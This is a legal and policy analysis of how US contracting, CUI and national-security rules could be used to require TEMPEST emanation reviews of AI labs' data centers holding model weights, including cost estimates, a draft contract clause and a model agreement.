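Part 2002 binds agencies and applies to companies only through agreements, such as contracts, grants, licenses and information-sharing arrangements. A company that accepts CUI under such an agreement must set up controlled environments for it and, outside them, keep it either under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier. The company must also take reasonable care that outsiders can't observe the information or overhear people discussing it. This duty gives advocates of wider TEMPEST review only a weak argument that companies must guard against a radio receiver in the parking lot, because Part 2002 deals with computer systems separately and limits what an agency may require of them.

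Those limits depend on whether the system is federal. A company's system counts as federal if it does processing for an agency that the agency might otherwise do itself. The agency may hold such a system to any additional requirement it sets for its own internal systems. The company's other systems are non-federal, even if they receive government information incidentally while the company supplies something other than processing. Agencies may not treat non-federal systems as their own, and must normally apply NIST's SP 800-171 to them, which lists security requirements for CUI on contractors' systems.

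An AI lab could unexpectedly end up running a federal system if it processes an agency's documents in its commercial data center, on machines that also serve the public. Part 2002 expressly includes systems with both government and private users, so these machines could count as a federal system even though the weights aren't CUI and the government doesn't own the building. The agency could then select PE-19, the NIST control on electromagnetic leakage, to protect its own documents. Because the weights would be in the memory of the same chips, shielding might well contain leakage from both.

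Whether a particular service qualifies is debatable. An agency that buys the standard subscription looks like a customer for a commercial product, while one that outsources a records office to the lab's model looks much more like the owner of a federal system. Many contracts will fall between the two, so the lab should find out how the agency views the arrangement before pricing the work.

### The search for emanations in NIST's requirements

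Three editions of SP 800-171 are in use for different purposes. Part 2002 still incorporates the original 2015 edition. The Pentagon enforces Revision 2, from 2020. NIST's current edition is Revision 3, from 2024. Revisions 2 and 3 contain no requirement to protect against emanations.

Revision 2 has 110 requirements, of which six concern physical protection:

- limit physical access to systems and equipment to authorized people
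- protect and monitor the building and its supporting infrastructure
- escort visitors and watch what they do
- keep logs of physical access
- control keys, locks, combinations and card readers
- protect CUI at alternate work sites, such as employees' homes

The requirement on supporting infrastructure comes closest to TEMPEST. NIST's explanatory note mentions eavesdropping on unencrypted transmissions, but the remedies it suggests are locked wiring closets, cable conduits and wiretap sensors. These would stop someone who can reach the cable but not someone picking up a signal from across the road.

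Revision 3 rearranges the family into five requirements: who may enter, monitoring, alternate work sites, control of entry, and access to transmission lines. It also leaves blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for details such as how often a company reviews its list of authorized people. An agency can set strict values for these parameters but can't use them to add new controls.

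NIST's *CUI Overlay*, a spreadsheet that accompanies Revision 3, starts from the moderate baseline in the SP 800-53 catalog and tailors it to protect confidentiality. The list omits PE-19 because that baseline doesn't include it.

A supplement, SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross), has tougher requirements for CUI associated with a critical program or a high value asset. Government-funded weights that a foreign intelligence service badly wanted would fit that description. The requirements, which are recommendations until an agency puts them in a contract, include two-person approval for sensitive actions, system isolation, and active searches for intruders. But the 2021 edition has no enhanced requirements for physical protection, and so none for emanations.

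NIST has since finalized Revision 3 of the supplement. According to NIST, the expanded requirements address access controls, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains. Emanations are not on that list. Anyone drafting a contract around the new edition should still check its full text for PE-19. The Pentagon's certification program draws on the 2021 edition.

### How an agency could add PE-19

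Most kinds of CUI are "CUI Basic", meaning that the law requires protection but doesn't specify the controls. An agency cannot demand more than SP 800-171 for CUI Basic on a company's own systems simply because it prefers stricter controls. Part 2002 forbids an agency from requiring controls at a "higher or different" level than the standard ones when it sends CUI Basic outside the agency. The Archives set this limit deliberately, explaining in the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) that it had revised the draft after comments to clarify what agencies may impose on outsiders.

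The rule against different controls has an exception for agreements that protect the information at above moderate confidentiality, and a lab could accept PE-19 in such an agreement. Raising the level to high wouldn't add PE-19, because the high baseline leaves it out too. An agreement that added PE-19 but kept the level at moderate might fall outside the exception and break the rule. A careful contracting officer would therefore raise the level and also name PE-19 in the agreement.

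The agreement should also name the reviewer. PE-19 requires protection against leakage, but it doesn't require a visit from a CTTA, the government's TEMPEST specialist. A lab could hire a private firm to measure its emissions, then argue that it had complied. An agency that wanted a TEMPEST review would have to write one into the agreement and find a CTTA whose department would spend staff time on an unclassified site.

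A new statute or regulation could remove the need to negotiate over the control by prescribing emanation protection for some category of information. That category would become "CUI Specified", and agencies would have to apply the prescribed controls. Weights would still need to fit the category and have the required connection to the government. NIST could instead add PE-19 to SP 800-171, but then a machine shop with a few Navy drawings would face the same requirement as an AI lab. NIST seems unlikely to do this while the Pentagon is trying to reduce the burden on small firms.

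Civilian contracts may get more uniform CUI terms. In January 2025 the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, proposed a standard clause. Agencies would use a form to identify the CUI in each contract. Companies would apply SP 800-171 Revision 2 to their own systems and report incidents within eight hours. Agencies could also require SP 800-172 for critical programs and high value assets. The proposal would not require a TEMPEST review. It has no legal force until the council issues a final rule, so a lab should confirm its status before signing a civilian contract.

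### CMMC levels and their cost

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's program for checking that contractors meet existing requirements in the CUI rules and the Pentagon's contract clauses. The costs below are the Pentagon's estimates for companies larger than small businesses, from its December 2023 proposed rule. The estimates for Levels 2 and 3 include the yearly affirmations of compliance over a three-year cycle.

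| Level | Requirements | Assessor | Estimated assessment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards, for contract information that isn't CUI | The company, every year | About $4,000 |
| 2, self-assessed | All 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The company, every three years | About $49,000 |
| 2, certified | The same 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years | About $118,000 |
| 3 | 24 more, from SP 800-172 | Pentagon staff, every three years | About $42,000 |

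These sums are trivial for an AI lab, but they cover only the assessment. For Levels 1 and 2, the Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the requirements, reasoning that contractors already had to meet them. For Level 3, it added $21.1 million in initial engineering for a larger company and about $4.1 million a year after that. The Small Business Administration put the cost of third-party certification at up to $593,800 for a small firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm. That is several times the Pentagon's figure for an assessment.

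A lab's costs could be much higher if its main weights were CUI. An ordinary contractor can keep its CUI on a few computers and limit the assessment to those. A lab serves its model from thousands of machines, often in other companies' buildings, and the assessment would have to cover all of them because each one holds all or part of the weights. Even so, an assessor at any level would check only the listed requirements, so a data center could get a perfect score without anyone measuring its emissions.

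Most of these assessments are on hold. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began Phase I in November 2025, relying mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have made third-party certification a routine requirement for contractors with CUI from November 10, 2026. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and ordered a 60-day review. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" as the reason. Self-assessments remain mandatory, and the department still uses them, along with some government-led assessments, to enforce SP 800-171 Revision 2.

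Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reported that a companion memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party Level 2 and government-assessed Level 3 certification from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. For now, the Pentagon has therefore withdrawn Level 3, the only level that draws on the enhanced requirements.

The review drew more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages, and over half of the respondents supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force in charge had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. According to the latest reports, the program is still in Phase I as of December 2026. Congress has separately ordered the Pentagon to include AI security in its contracting rules, so the levels may change again.

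### Liability for a false score

The pause makes contractors' self-assessments more important. A contractor that assesses itself against SP 800-171 enters its score in a Pentagon database, where contracting officers can see it. If the company knowingly reports a false score to win or keep a contract, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Byte Back warned that the scores could become key evidence in such investigations.

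The defense contractor MORSECORP, for example, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in 2021. A consultant told the company in 2022 that its true score was minus 142, but it didn't correct the score it had reported until 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025.

A lab that accepted PE-19 in a contract would take on the same kind of risk, with less idea of how to avoid it. It can check for itself whether it logs visitors, but it can't easily tell whether its emissions are low enough, because the government's thresholds are classified and PE-19 doesn't supply any. Before signing, the lab should get the agency to specify which test counts as compliance, or to agree that a CTTA's written finding will determine whether the lab complies.

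## Defense contract clauses and the AI security framework Congress ordered

A contract can require a TEMPEST review of a site that holds no classified information, as long as the company agrees. Pentagon contracts are therefore a more promising route to reviewing sites that hold a lab's unclassified weights than a facility clearance or the CUI rules. The Pentagon already has a standard clause on compromising emanations, but it covers equipment rather than sites and probably doesn't apply to the hall where a lab trained its model. In December 2025 Congress ordered a security framework for AI contractors that names model weights and could apply more broadly. As of July 2026, the Pentagon had not written that framework into its contracting rules. A program office that wants a review could get one sooner by adding a two-sentence clause to its contract.

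### The emanations clause

The Pentagon adds its own clauses to federal contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Clause 252.239-7000, *Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019), requires a contractor to provide or use only information technology that is currently accredited against emanations. The default standard is NSTISSAM TEMPEST 1-92, the National Security Agency's laboratory test for equipment, but the contract can name another. The contracting officer can ask to see the accreditation documents. The government can also run its own tests at the installation site or the contractor's facility, even on already accredited equipment.

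If accepted equipment proves deficient within a year of proper installation, the contractor must correct or replace it at no cost to the government, unless a warranty clause in the contract provides otherwise. If the contractor modifies the equipment, a new one-year period starts for the modification. The clause doesn't mention the cost of getting the accreditation, so a bidder has to include it in the price. The 1995 industrial security manual was much more favorable to contractors because it let them charge countermeasures directly to the contract.

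The decision to include the clause belongs to the "requiring activity", the office that wants the product. DFARS 239.7102-2, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compromising emanations* (2004), makes that office give the contracting officer four things when it wants protection:

- the standard the equipment must meet
- the markings that will identify certified equipment
- the inspection and acceptance requirements
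- the date until which the accreditation counts as current

The Pentagon has since moved these rules. On February 1, 2026, contracting officers began using replacement text under class deviations, which are standing instructions to depart from the published regulation. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* (2026) leaves the old subpart empty. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) puts the same four duties in a new section, 240.373-3, and keeps the clause under its old number. The department revised that text in July 2026 and kept the clause.

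Under the new section, the requiring activity must also determine, "for all acquisitions", whether the information technology needs protection against compromising emanations. The program office is therefore supposed to make this determination every time the Pentagon buys a computer system or an AI service. The section doesn't limit protection to classified information, which is unusual among TEMPEST rules. The text would allow an official to require protection for unclassified weights, though doing so would probably depart from normal practice. The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, a 2021 filing on the clause's paperwork burden, describes the clause's purpose as safeguarding "national security information".

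In the same filing, officials counted the awards that contained the clause in fiscal years 2017 to 2019 and estimated an average of 817 contractors and 5,929 responses a year. The next filing, the Department of Defense's *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Part 239* (2024), raised the estimate to 1,880 contractors and 16,172 responses, with no explanation for the increase. The response figures estimate how often contractors send in accreditation documents, and they may be too high because contractors have to send documents only when a contracting officer asks.

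Either way, the clause is an ordinary part of defense buying. The department estimates that each response takes half an hour, for a total of 8,086 hours a year in the later filing. At the department's 2021 rate of $47 an hour, that is about $380,000 a year across all contractors. These figures cover only paperwork, and neither filing includes an estimate of the cost of designing, testing or buying the accredited equipment.

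### Why the clause misses the training hall

The clause covers technology that the contractor provides or uses under the contract. Federal purchasing rules treat a contractor's equipment as the agency's information technology only if the contract requires its use or the contractor relies on it to a significant extent to perform the service. They exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to the contract.

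Suppose that a lab finishes training a model in March and sells the Pentagon access in June. The servers that process the Pentagon's queries are arguably in use under the contract, but the training hall is not, because the lab trained the model earlier, at its own expense and for all its customers. The result would be different if the Pentagon paid for the training run, since the lab would then be using the hall to perform the contract.

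The government's right to run its own tests is even narrower, because it applies only to technology "delivered under this contract". A lab that sells access over a network might not deliver any equipment. In that case, a contract with the clause would still require the lab to use accredited machines, but the government would have a weak claim to test them.

The clause's approach to leakage also suits a radio or a laptop better than a data center. A testing laboratory accredits a piece of equipment by measuring it, whereas TEMPEST reviewers assess the whole site and may find ordinary equipment good enough. Commercial AI servers are unlikely to be accredited, and an AI lab can't replace tens of thousands of them with shielded versions that no manufacturer sells. A contracting officer who inserted the clause unchanged would probably get no bids. The officer could instead use the clause's option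 to name another standard, one that covers the building, but someone would have to write that standard.

The Pentagon's cloud clause, 252.239-7010, comes closer to giving a reviewer access to a building. A contractor that provides cloud services must let the government into any of its facilities that hold government data, for audits, inspections and similar activities "as authorized by law or regulation". A CTTA, the government's TEMPEST specialist, could perhaps use this right to enter a hall where a lab runs its model on Pentagon documents. But the right covers only entry, so the CTTA couldn't order changes. It also doesn't extend to a training hall that holds no government data.

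Another existing clause requires contractors on national security systems to mitigate supply chain risk. That includes the risk of spying, but only by an adversary who subverts the system's design, manufacture or operation. Someone who picks up the system's emissions from the parking lot hasn't subverted it, so this clause doesn't apply either.

### What section 1513 requires

Congress gave the Pentagon a broader instruction in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025 (full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, and then amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it.

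The covered technology is any AI system the department acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. The law lists source code, model weights, training methods, training data and evaluation software. The covered contractors are those that develop, deploy, store or host such technology for the department under a contract "or other agreement."

This wording may well cover a lab's commercial copy of a model. It protects the weights of the acquired system, which are the same whether they are stored in a Pentagon enclave or in the lab's own data center. Once a lab counts as a covered contractor because it hosts the model for the Pentagon, the requirements can apply to covered technology the lab stores anywhere. Under the facility clearance and CUI rules, by contrast, two identical files can have different legal status.

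A lab could object that the Pentagon doesn't acquire an AI system when it buys a subscription. That argument seems weak, since Congress included contractors that merely host a system. The lab could also argue that Congress meant to protect only the department's copy. This is a reasonable argument, because the opening provision describes the purpose as reducing risks to the department "from the use of such technologies", and a theft from the commercial hall threatens the department less directly. The Pentagon will have to settle this when it writes the rules.

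Congress required the framework to cover theft and unintended exposure of AI systems, insider threats, supply chains, tampering, staff training and monitoring, but did not mention emanations. It also told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible. That series includes the catalog with PE-19, the control on electromagnetic leakage, so the Pentagon could add protection against emanations by selecting that existing control.

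The best argument for TEMPEST review comes from the provision on extreme risks. The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". National TEMPEST policies apply to national security systems, so an official could reasonably conclude that a lab with one of the most capable models should have its emanations assessed as the operator of such a system would.

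It is less certain how much this would achieve. The same provision refers to risks from "cyber threat actors", and a lab's lawyers would argue that a spy with an antenna isn't one. Reviewers also often require no TEMPEST countermeasures for national security systems inside the United States, because they consider the threat too low. Similar protection might therefore mean that an official looks at a map and a floor plan and decides that the site needs no countermeasures, which would still be more review than commercial data centers get now.

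Congress also required the Pentagon to weigh the costs and benefits of these requirements before imposing them, including the effect on American technological leadership. The department must specifically weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security gained. It must also tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's work, so a company that only stores weights could face different rules from one that trains them. A desk review or a wider fence would probably pass this test easily. Shielding a finished hall would be hard to justify without evidence that someone could recover weights from its signals.

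Section 1513 doesn't specify who would inspect a site. Because the framework is supposed to extend existing programs such as CMMC, CMMC's assessors would presumably do it by default, and they aren't CTTAs. A rule that called for TEMPEST review would have to explicitly assign the work to a CTTA.

### The framework since December 2025

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update within 180 days, which is June 16, 2026, according to the law firm Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The same alert notes that CMMC began with the defense act for fiscal 2020 and took effect only in late 2025. A similar pace would put enforceable AI requirements around 2031.

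The July 2026 revision of the Pentagon's information security rules would have been a natural place to start implementing section 1513, but the department's cover memo did not list that section among the orders and rulings the revision implements. The revision instead removed security requirements, because it carried out the suspension of CMMC's second phase. CMMC is the main existing program onto which Congress had told the Pentagon to build the AI framework.

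A related provision, section 1512, covers AI that the department uses. It required a department-wide security policy within 180 days, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. It also required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on current practices, gaps and commercial security products. Three weeks before that deadline, a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, argued that the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon.

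The most relevant part of the report is its last item, in which the department must identify any further authorities or legislation it needs to secure AI models (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*). If the Pentagon thinks it lacks the power to send reviewers into commercial data centers, the report was its chance to ask for it. Anyone planning to use this route should check whether the armed services committees have received the report and whether any of it is public.

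Other parts of the 2026 act could lead to security requirements for labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a Pentagon team, created by section 1533, that must write a framework, including security requirements, for assessing AI models before the department buys them. The team could in principle ask about a lab's physical sites, but its main subject is how well the models perform.

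The fiscal 2027 bill, in the version that a House subcommittee released in May 2026, would not change the section 1513 framework. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes two relevant proposals: a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a process for quickly approving new AI models on Pentagon platforms. The bill's own sections 1512 and 1513 cover other subjects. Congress was still working on the annual defense bill at the start of December 2026, so these provisions may have changed.

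A Senate bill, S. 4656, targets the labs more directly. The text on GovInfo defines a covered contractor as a company that develops or provides a frontier AI model to the department, and it includes the theft of model weights among covered incidents. But reporting rules would do little about emanations, because eavesdropping on them leaves no trace for the lab to report.

### A clause that would work now

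A program office that wanted a TEMPEST review of a lab's training site wouldn't have to wait for the framework. In plain words, the shortest clause that would do the job is something like this:

> The Contractor shall let a government CTTA conduct a TEMPEST review of every site where it trains or stores the weights of any model it supplies, or intends to supply, under this contract. The Contractor shall install any countermeasures the Contracting Officer orders after the review. The Contractor shall obtain the same rights from the owner and operator of each site.

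The clause covers sites, which avoids accrediting servers one by one. It includes models that the lab intends to supply because the review is most useful before and during training. Once training ends and the lab has moved the weights elsewhere, reviewing the old hall does not protect that model. The clause gives the final decision to the contracting officer because a CTTA normally only recommends countermeasures.

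A real contract would need more than this clause. The lab would want a limit on what the contracting officer can make it spend, and a deadline after which it could proceed if no CTTA had arrived. The government would need a department willing to lend a CTTA, since the clause binds only the lab. The parties could also attach a technical standard, such as the SL5 draft, so the lab would have some idea what to build before the review.

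For the details, they could borrow from Boeing's *Tempest Requirements* (2004), a clause that the company used with its own suppliers. Suppliers could choose among certified equipment, a shielded enclosure, and ordinary equipment with enough controlled space around it. They had to send Boeing the facts that an assessor would need, including:

- the make and model of each machine, and its room
- the hours of classified processing, and whether an outsider could work them out
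- the radius of the controlled area, and the fences, walls and visitor rules that defined it
- any unfiltered phone lines, power lines, ducts or water pipes that crossed the boundary

A lab could answer nearly all of these questions about a training hall. Boeing's clause applied only to equipment that processed classified information, but that limit is easy to remove. The clause also barred suppliers from starting classified work until Boeing gave written permission. The equivalent for a lab would be a ban on training until the government approved the site, and a lab would fight such a ban much harder than the review itself.

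### Would it bind a cloud landlord?

Labs often train models in buildings they don't own. A contract between the Pentagon and a lab doesn't bind the landlord, so the second sentence of the draft makes the lab responsible for getting the landlord's consent. If the landlord refused, the lab would have to move the work or break its Pentagon contract.

Defense contracts usually solve this with flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts. Boeing's clause worked this way, and the Pentagon's cloud clause flows down to every subcontract that may involve cloud services, even commercial ones. The standard emanations clause has no flow-down provision. Even if it had one, a landlord could argue that its lease with the lab wasn't a subcontract, because the lab signed it years earlier to serve its whole business. The draft avoids that argument by referring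 to owners and operators.

Section 1513 has a similar gap. A landlord that hosts a lab's weights but has no agreement with the Pentagon isn't a covered contractor, so the new DFARS rules could apply to it only through flow-down clauses. The largest cloud companies have Pentagon agreements and may be covered when they host AI for the department.

Those companies also have the most reason to cooperate, because they want more defense work. A property company that leases out a building shell and supplies the power has less reason to. Other tenants make consent harder to get, since a reviewer might want filters on a shared power supply or control over a shared parking lot. A lab that expects to accept such a clause should negotiate these rights when it signs the lease, because it will have much less leverage once its servers are installed.

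### Could the lab refuse?

A lab can refuse any term before it signs. After that, its power to refuse depends on the type of contract. The standard commercial terms allow changes only by written agreement of both sides, so the Pentagon couldn't add a TEMPEST review to a commercial contract already in force without the lab's consent. It could, however, make the review a condition of renewal.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the best evidence of what happens when an AI lab refuses the department's contract terms. In mid-2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the department announced new contract language allowing it "any lawful use" of AI systems. Anthropic would not drop its bans on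 using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in March.

The dispute shows that a lab can refuse terms it strongly objects to, and that the government may do far more in response than end one contract. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute, so the Pentagon had another supplier. A lab that refused a TEMPEST review would have to consider whether a competitor would accept one.

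However, the supply chain power would be a poor fit for a refusal of this kind. Under the Pentagon's rules, officials can use it to exclude a company from work on national security systems only if the risk is that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. A lab's reluctance to let a reviewer measure its building is hard to describe that way. Officials also need an intelligence risk assessment, a written finding that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and a notice to Congress.

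The bigger obstacle may be the Pentagon's own priorities. It fought Anthropic for more freedom to use models, and its leaders have pressed for speed. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for program managers, describes a January 2026 memorandum from Hegseth with an "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to get the newest commercial models into the department within 30 days of their release. A program manager under that pressure would probably drop a TEMPEST clause if it might delay a model. This is another reason to review data centers instead of models, because one review can cover every model that the lab trains at a site for several years.

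My guess is that most labs would accept the review, which costs them little, and bargain over the countermeasures, which could require expensive construction.

### Commercial purchases and other transactions

The Pentagon prefers to buy AI as a commercial product, and it normally buys cloud services on the provider's commercial terms. A contracting officer needs written approval from the head of the contracting activity to buy non-commercial information technology above a fairly low dollar threshold. The instructions for many neighboring clauses expressly cover commercial purchases, but the instruction for the emanations clause doesn't, so a contracting officer could reasonably leave it out of a commercial AI contract.

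The parties could still agree to a TEMPEST review. Commercial buying rules discourage terms that private customers wouldn't normally ask for, but they allow exceptions, and the cloud rules require commercial terms to be consistent with the agency's needs. The program office would have to document why it needs the review. Requiring the review in all its AI contracts would be harder for the Pentagon, because it would normally have to publish the proposed clause and take public comments.

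Many of the labs' defense agreements aren't ordinary contracts. OpenAI's 2025 award, for example, was a prototype "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement that Congress created to attract companies that avoid government contracting. Most federal purchasing rules don't apply to these agreements, so the emanations clause is never included automatically, and the commercial-item rules can't block a custom clause. The two sides can agree to include a TEMPEST review. A lab couldn't avoid the future Section 1513 framework by choosing this form, because Congress defined a covered contractor as a company with a contract "or other agreement".

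## Voluntary agreements between labs and the government

A lab can also agree to a TEMPEST review without selling the government anything. The agreements labs have already signed probably don't provide for one, because, as publicly described, they give officials access to models and don't cover the buildings where labs keep the weights. But in June 2026 President Trump told the NSA and several departments to help "willing" companies protect their most advanced AI, including through better physical security at data centers. That instruction is the best basis for an agreed review, although it doesn't provide a CTTA or any money.

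### The testing agreements

NIST's AI center, CAISI, tests new models by agreement with their developers. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. In an October release, the NSA (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier lab. They could contain an unpublished term about data centers, but it would be out of place because a tester can query a model without knowing where the weights are.

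Trump called for a second arrangement in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model" based on the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Officials may not use the framework as authority to require licenses.

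The order's closest provision to physical security for buildings is a list of conditions on the government's access, which includes cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. These requirements seem meant to protect the model while officials are using it. A lab could cite them to ask whether the government's test site leaks signals, but an official would struggle to use them to inspect the lab's data center. The threshold is also a poor fit for TEMPEST review, because the framework would exclude a very valuable model that is bad at hacking.

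The NSA helps develop the program's classified benchmark, and its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are covered. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by late August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. All of this work concerns what the models can do, but it may make a TEMPEST review easier to arrange because the NSA and the labs presumably now have contacts and confidentiality terms that they could reuse.

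### The offer to willing companies

A lab that wants a review would do better to start from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. He gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center, which is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. The partnerships may include:

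- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centers
- technical support like the support that defense contractors get

A TEMPEST review would fit under physical security or technical support. It could also count as joint research, because it isn't yet clear how much an eavesdropper could learn from a working AI data center.

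The 120 days ended on October 3. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the NSA announced on December 8 that it was working with labs against foreign threats that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The statement doesn't mention data centers. On its website, the NSA says the center's subject is protecting AI systems from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". Capturing emanations with an antenna outside the fence may count as theft but is hardly a digital attack, so a lab should ask for an emanations review by name.

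### May the NSA or a CTTA assess a private system?

A week after the June 5 memorandum, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026) replaced the rules for the NSA's wider security role. It rescinded the 1990 directive that had settled the dispute over the NSA's reach into civilian computing. The NSA's director is still National Manager for national security systems, and CNSS still writes the rules for them. The 1990 directive denied both the director and CNSS authority over other systems. NSPM-12 has no equivalent sentence, but this probably changes little because all the powers it grants are tied to national security systems.

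Two of those powers resemble a TEMPEST review. The NSA provides security services and technical help to owners and operators of national security systems who ask for it. It can also examine such systems for "vulnerability to foreign interception and exploitation", after notifying the chief information officer of the agency that owns or operates them. Neither power covers a lab's commercial data hall, because it isn't a national security system.

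The NSA may also work with private companies to carry out these duties. Its lawyers could argue that checking a lab's data center helps protect the national security systems that run the lab's model. That argument is fair if the Pentagon already uses the model, but weak if no agency has bought it.

The June 5 memorandum is broader because its offer of help doesn't depend on whether the company runs a national security system. But a president can't give an agency new legal powers or money by memorandum, and officials may carry out this one only as existing law and appropriations allow. The NSA would therefore need some other authority to spend staff time on a private building. It already offers free security services to defense contractors, so a lab with a Pentagon contract would be an easier case.

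A lab could ask the Energy Department for a CTTA instead of the NSA, since the department is also supposed to form partnerships. The public TEMPEST rules specify which sites a department must consider, and they appear to leave it free to lend its CTTA to a consenting company. A CTTA is therefore probably allowed to assess a private system if the lab asks, or if an agency asks and the lab agrees. None of these documents would authorize a CTTA to enter without the lab's consent. The findings would be only advisory unless the lab had agreed in advance to follow them.

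The TEMPEST policies may be changing. Trump gave CNSS 90 days to review all its policies, directives and instructions, and another 90 days, until around December 9, 2026, to rescind or harmonize the ones it identified. The review includes CNSSP 300 and CNSSI 7000, so a lab should confirm that both are still in force before it signs an agreement that refers to them.

### Choosing a legal instrument

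A cooperative research and development agreement would suit an AI lab best. Under the NISPOM's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services and equipment to a joint project, with or without reimbursement, but can't pay its partner. The partner can contribute money as well as staff and equipment. By statute, the government may not disclose trade secrets it gets from the partner.

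The project has to be a specified piece of research or development that fits the federal laboratory's mission. A study of what AI servers emit, and from how far away someone could exploit those emissions, would probably qualify, but a routine inspection wouldn't. The AI lab's data center could be the test site. The AI lab would also need staff with security clearances and approved storage for any classified findings.

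A memorandum of understanding is quicker to sign. It usually records what the two sides intend without binding either, and many labs would probably prefer it for that reason. It can't give the agency legal authority or funds it doesn't already have.

The lab could also offer to pay for the CTTA's time. Agencies must normally hand money they receive to the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep it, so the payment might never reach the office that did the work. A cooperative research agreement avoids this problem because the statute authorizing it lets a federal laboratory accept and use its partner's funds.

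A lab with no classified contract could perhaps get a few people cleared under section 117.22 of the NISPOM, which covers a Department of Homeland Security program for sharing classified information with companies that run critical infrastructure. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides who takes part and who is eligible for a personal clearance. The department also takes on much of the work that a cleared company's own security officer would do.

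However, the program exists to further "cybersecurity information sharing", which might well include a warning that a foreign service was collecting signals near data centers. The section doesn't provide for a visit by a CTTA, and Homeland Security's right to inspect participants covers how they protect the classified information it gives them. A lab could sensibly combine a cooperative research agreement for the measurements with Section 117.22 clearances for the two or three people who need to hear about the threat.

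### A model agreement

The terms could run roughly like this:

1. The lab and the agency name the buildings, limit the review to emanations and schedule it before the next major training run. They also agree on who will pay.
2. The lab hands over floor plans, equipment lists, cable and pipe routes, guard schedules and the distance to the fence. It keeps its weights, source code and customer lists, because the CTTA doesn't need them.
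3. If the CTTA wants to take measurements, the lab runs a dummy model on invented data during the test. Otherwise an antenna that picks up the lab's signals might also pick up its customers' conversations.
4. The lab nominates at least two people for clearances: an engineer who can design changes to the building and an executive who can approve the spending.
5. The CTTA writes two reports. The classified one covers the threat and the thresholds. The unclassified one tells the lab's builders what to install or move, and where, without the reasons.
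6. The lab installs the countermeasures by an agreed date, up to a spending limit. Above the limit, it can refuse if it explains why in writing.
7. The agency keeps the site data and the reports on a classified system, shows them only to named offices, and doesn't use them for intelligence collection, law enforcement or contract decisions. Either side may announce that a review took place, but not what it found.
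8. Either side can leave on 30 days' notice. The agency then destroys the site data, the lab keeps the unclassified report, and the secrecy obligations continue.

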